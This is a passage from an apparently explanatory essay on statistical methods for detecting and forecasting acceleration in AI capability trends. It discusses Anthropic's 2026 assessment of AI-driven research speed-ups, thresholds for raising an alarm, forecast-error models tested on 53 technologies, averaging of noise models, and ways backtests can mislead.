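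Anthropic followed this pattern in April 2026, when its slope ratio pointed to an acceleration. It accepted that its trend had bent upwards and investigated why. The people behind the gains it could identify said that the AI models available at the time had not helped them significantly. Staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview multiplied their productivity by about four, but Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress this way would take roughly ten times that. It also checked early claims that the model had made major research contributions on its own, and found that the contributions were smaller than first thought or different in kind. Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled its pace of progress.

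Some of this evidence is hard for outsiders to use. Anthropic considers the research gains its most direct evidence, but it could not publish the details, and it was assessing itself. How much productivity gains speed up progress is also disputed. Redwood Research estimates that a true fourfold speed-up in labour would only about double the pace of progress. Staff may overstate their own gains, in which case the two estimates conflict less. Todd looks outside the laboratories at the price of computing power, which should rise if algorithms improve quickly relative to the supply of chips.

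Anthropic's threshold also requires AI to be a likely cause of the acceleration, so the probability that the company has crossed it is lower than the probability of an acceleration. If the probability of an acceleration is 62% and the chance that AI caused it is 50%, the probability of both is 31%. The acceleration must also be sustained, which no test can confirm soon after a break in the trend.

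One argument for a strict threshold is that many detectors may be running at once. If five forecasters watched five series with unrelated errors, each with a false positive rate of 38%, at least one would raise an alarm 91% of the time even if none of the series were accelerating. Readers mostly hear about the one that did. After several such alarms they may ignore a real one, a risk that a calculation for a single test leaves out. A strict threshold is also better when the response is expensive or hard to reverse, such as halting a training run or moving a published forecast forward by several years.

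Much of the disagreement goes away if each response has its own threshold. For the twelve releases, a forecaster could check other evidence when the estimated change passes 6 points a year and revise the main forecast only above 11. The estimate of 9.9 would then justify checking other evidence but not revising the main forecast. The forecaster should set both thresholds in advance, because a result that misses the stricter one is tempting to relabel as an early warning.

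### Carrying the noise model into the forecast

The noise model that sets the threshold should also set the width of the forecast. For a line fitted to $n$ scores with independent noise, the variance of the forecast error at date $t^*$ is

$$\sigma^2\left[1+\frac1n+\frac{(t^*-\bar t)^2}{\sum(t_i-\bar t)^2}\right]$$

The first term is the noise in the new score itself, and the other two are errors in the fitted line. For a random walk with drift, Farmer and Lafond use

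$$\sigma^2\left(\tau+\frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is now the size of the shock in each step, $\tau$ is the number of steps ahead and $m$ is the number of past steps used to estimate the average. The first term is the accumulation of future shocks, which would be there even if the forecaster knew the true pace exactly. The second comes from the error in the estimated pace, and it catches up with the first when the forecast looks as far ahead as the data look back.

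When the size of the shocks is estimated from $m$ steps, the errors follow Student's t distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. The average squared error, in units of the estimated shock variance, then grows by a factor of $(m-1)/(m-3)$, which is 2 for five steps and 1.25 for eleven.

For irregular releases, the random-walk formula still works if $m$ and $\tau$ are in years and $\sigma$ is the size of a year's shocks. These are the forecasts for the twelve-release series with a constant pace and 95% intervals, treating the size of the noise as known:

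| Years after the last release | Line with independent noise | Random walk with drift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 ± 5 | 151 ± 11 |
| 2 | 160 ± 6 | 166 ± 18 |
| 3 | 174 ± 8 | 182 ± 24 |

The random-walk forecast is higher because the latest score, 135, is about 4 points above the straight line. Its interval is also two to three times as wide.

### Testing the formula on 53 technologies

No capability series is long enough to show whether real forecast errors behave like this. Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on the costs of 53 technologies, including transistors, solar modules and many industrial chemicals. Treating each past year as the present, they estimated the average yearly change from the previous five changes and forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead, which gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the estimated size of that technology's shocks to put all the errors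 on the same scale.

The squared errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large. Farmer and Lafond attribute the gap to shocks that spill over into the next year. In their extended model, each yearly change contains that year's new shock plus a fraction $\theta$ of the previous one. A value of 0.63 reproduced the errors at nearly every horizon, and the errors also had the shape that Student's distribution predicts. Over a long horizon, it multiplies the variance from accumulated shocks by

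$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}=1.9$$

which makes intervals about 1.4 times as wide.

The value of $\theta$ can matter a lot for the probability of unlikely outcomes. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes up to 2013 to estimate a chance of about 5% that solar modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. The same calculation with $\theta=0$ gives about 1%.

There is little evidence for $\theta = 0.63$ apart from the errors it was chosen to match. Estimating $\theta$ from each technology's own data and averaging gave 0.25, which was inconsistent with the pooled errors. Farmer and Lafond also began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 that showed no significant improvement over their full record. A forecaster at the time could not have known which to drop, so the test may somewhat overstate how accurate the forecasts were. For capability scores, measurement error makes successive steps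 negatively correlated, so widening the intervals by a factor of 1.4 could be too much.

The errors also kept shrinking as the window grew from 4 to 16 yearly changes, which favours a long baseline unless there is good evidence of a break. Technologies that improved faster had larger shocks, almost in proportion. If that is true of AI, a forecaster who concludes that the pace has doubled should expect more scatter too.

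### Averaging forecasts

A forecaster who is unsure about the noise should average the probabilities that the noise models give to an outcome, rather than the widths of their intervals. At two years, the line with independent noise gives almost no chance of a score above 180, and the random walk gives 6%, so with equal weights the chance is 3%. Averaging the half-widths of the two intervals gives ±12 points. The combined forecast has a standard deviation of 7.4 points, which gives ±15 under a normal approximation. This interval is wider because the two central forecasts also differ.

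The possible acceleration enters the forecast the same way. Two years after the last release, the straight line reaches 160 and the broken line 174. Weighting the two lines by a 54% chance that the pace has changed gives a central forecast of 168, whether or not the test is significant at the 5% level. A forecaster who switches completely from one line to the other when an estimate crosses a threshold will sometimes move a forecast by years because of a single data point.

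Averaging forecasts can't remove an error they all share. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared two ways of forecasting the costs of historical technologies, extrapolating them over time (Moore's law) and over cumulative production (Wright's law). In the vast majority of cases, both methods erred in the same direction by a similar amount. AI forecasts based on time and those based on training compute may well share errors in the same way.

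### When backtests mislead

A forecaster can choose weights for the noise models by backtesting them, which means making forecasts from past data and comparing them with what happened next. In a short series, these forecasts overlap heavily. With 12 releases and a window of five steps, a forecaster can make 21 forecasts, all of them about the last six releases. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this overlap by simulating data for every technology and repeating the whole backtest on each simulated dataset. A forecaster with one capability series can do this too, but will usually find that the noise models perform too similarly to rank.

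Checks of interval width have the same weakness. If a backtest contains three separate periods, a method whose "90%" intervals cover only 60% of outcomes will still pass all three about one time in five. A short backtest can also miss large jumps. If they come on average every three years, a two-year backtest has about an even chance of containing none, and narrow intervals around a straight line will then score better. If the backtest does contain a jump, the best score may go to whichever curve happened to bend at the right moment.

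Later information can also leak into the forecasts. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) warns that this can happen when the forecast date moves forward through a series, for example if someone smoothed or rescaled the whole series first. Capability indexes are especially vulnerable because each refit revises old scores using new models and benchmarks. A fair backtest needs the scores as they stood on each forecast date.

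Forecasters can also get a flattering result by choosing the horizon after seeing the errors, since a favourite curve will usually rank first at some horizon. Epoch AI calculated errors at five horizons, from the next release to a year ahead, but chose the six-month one in advance.
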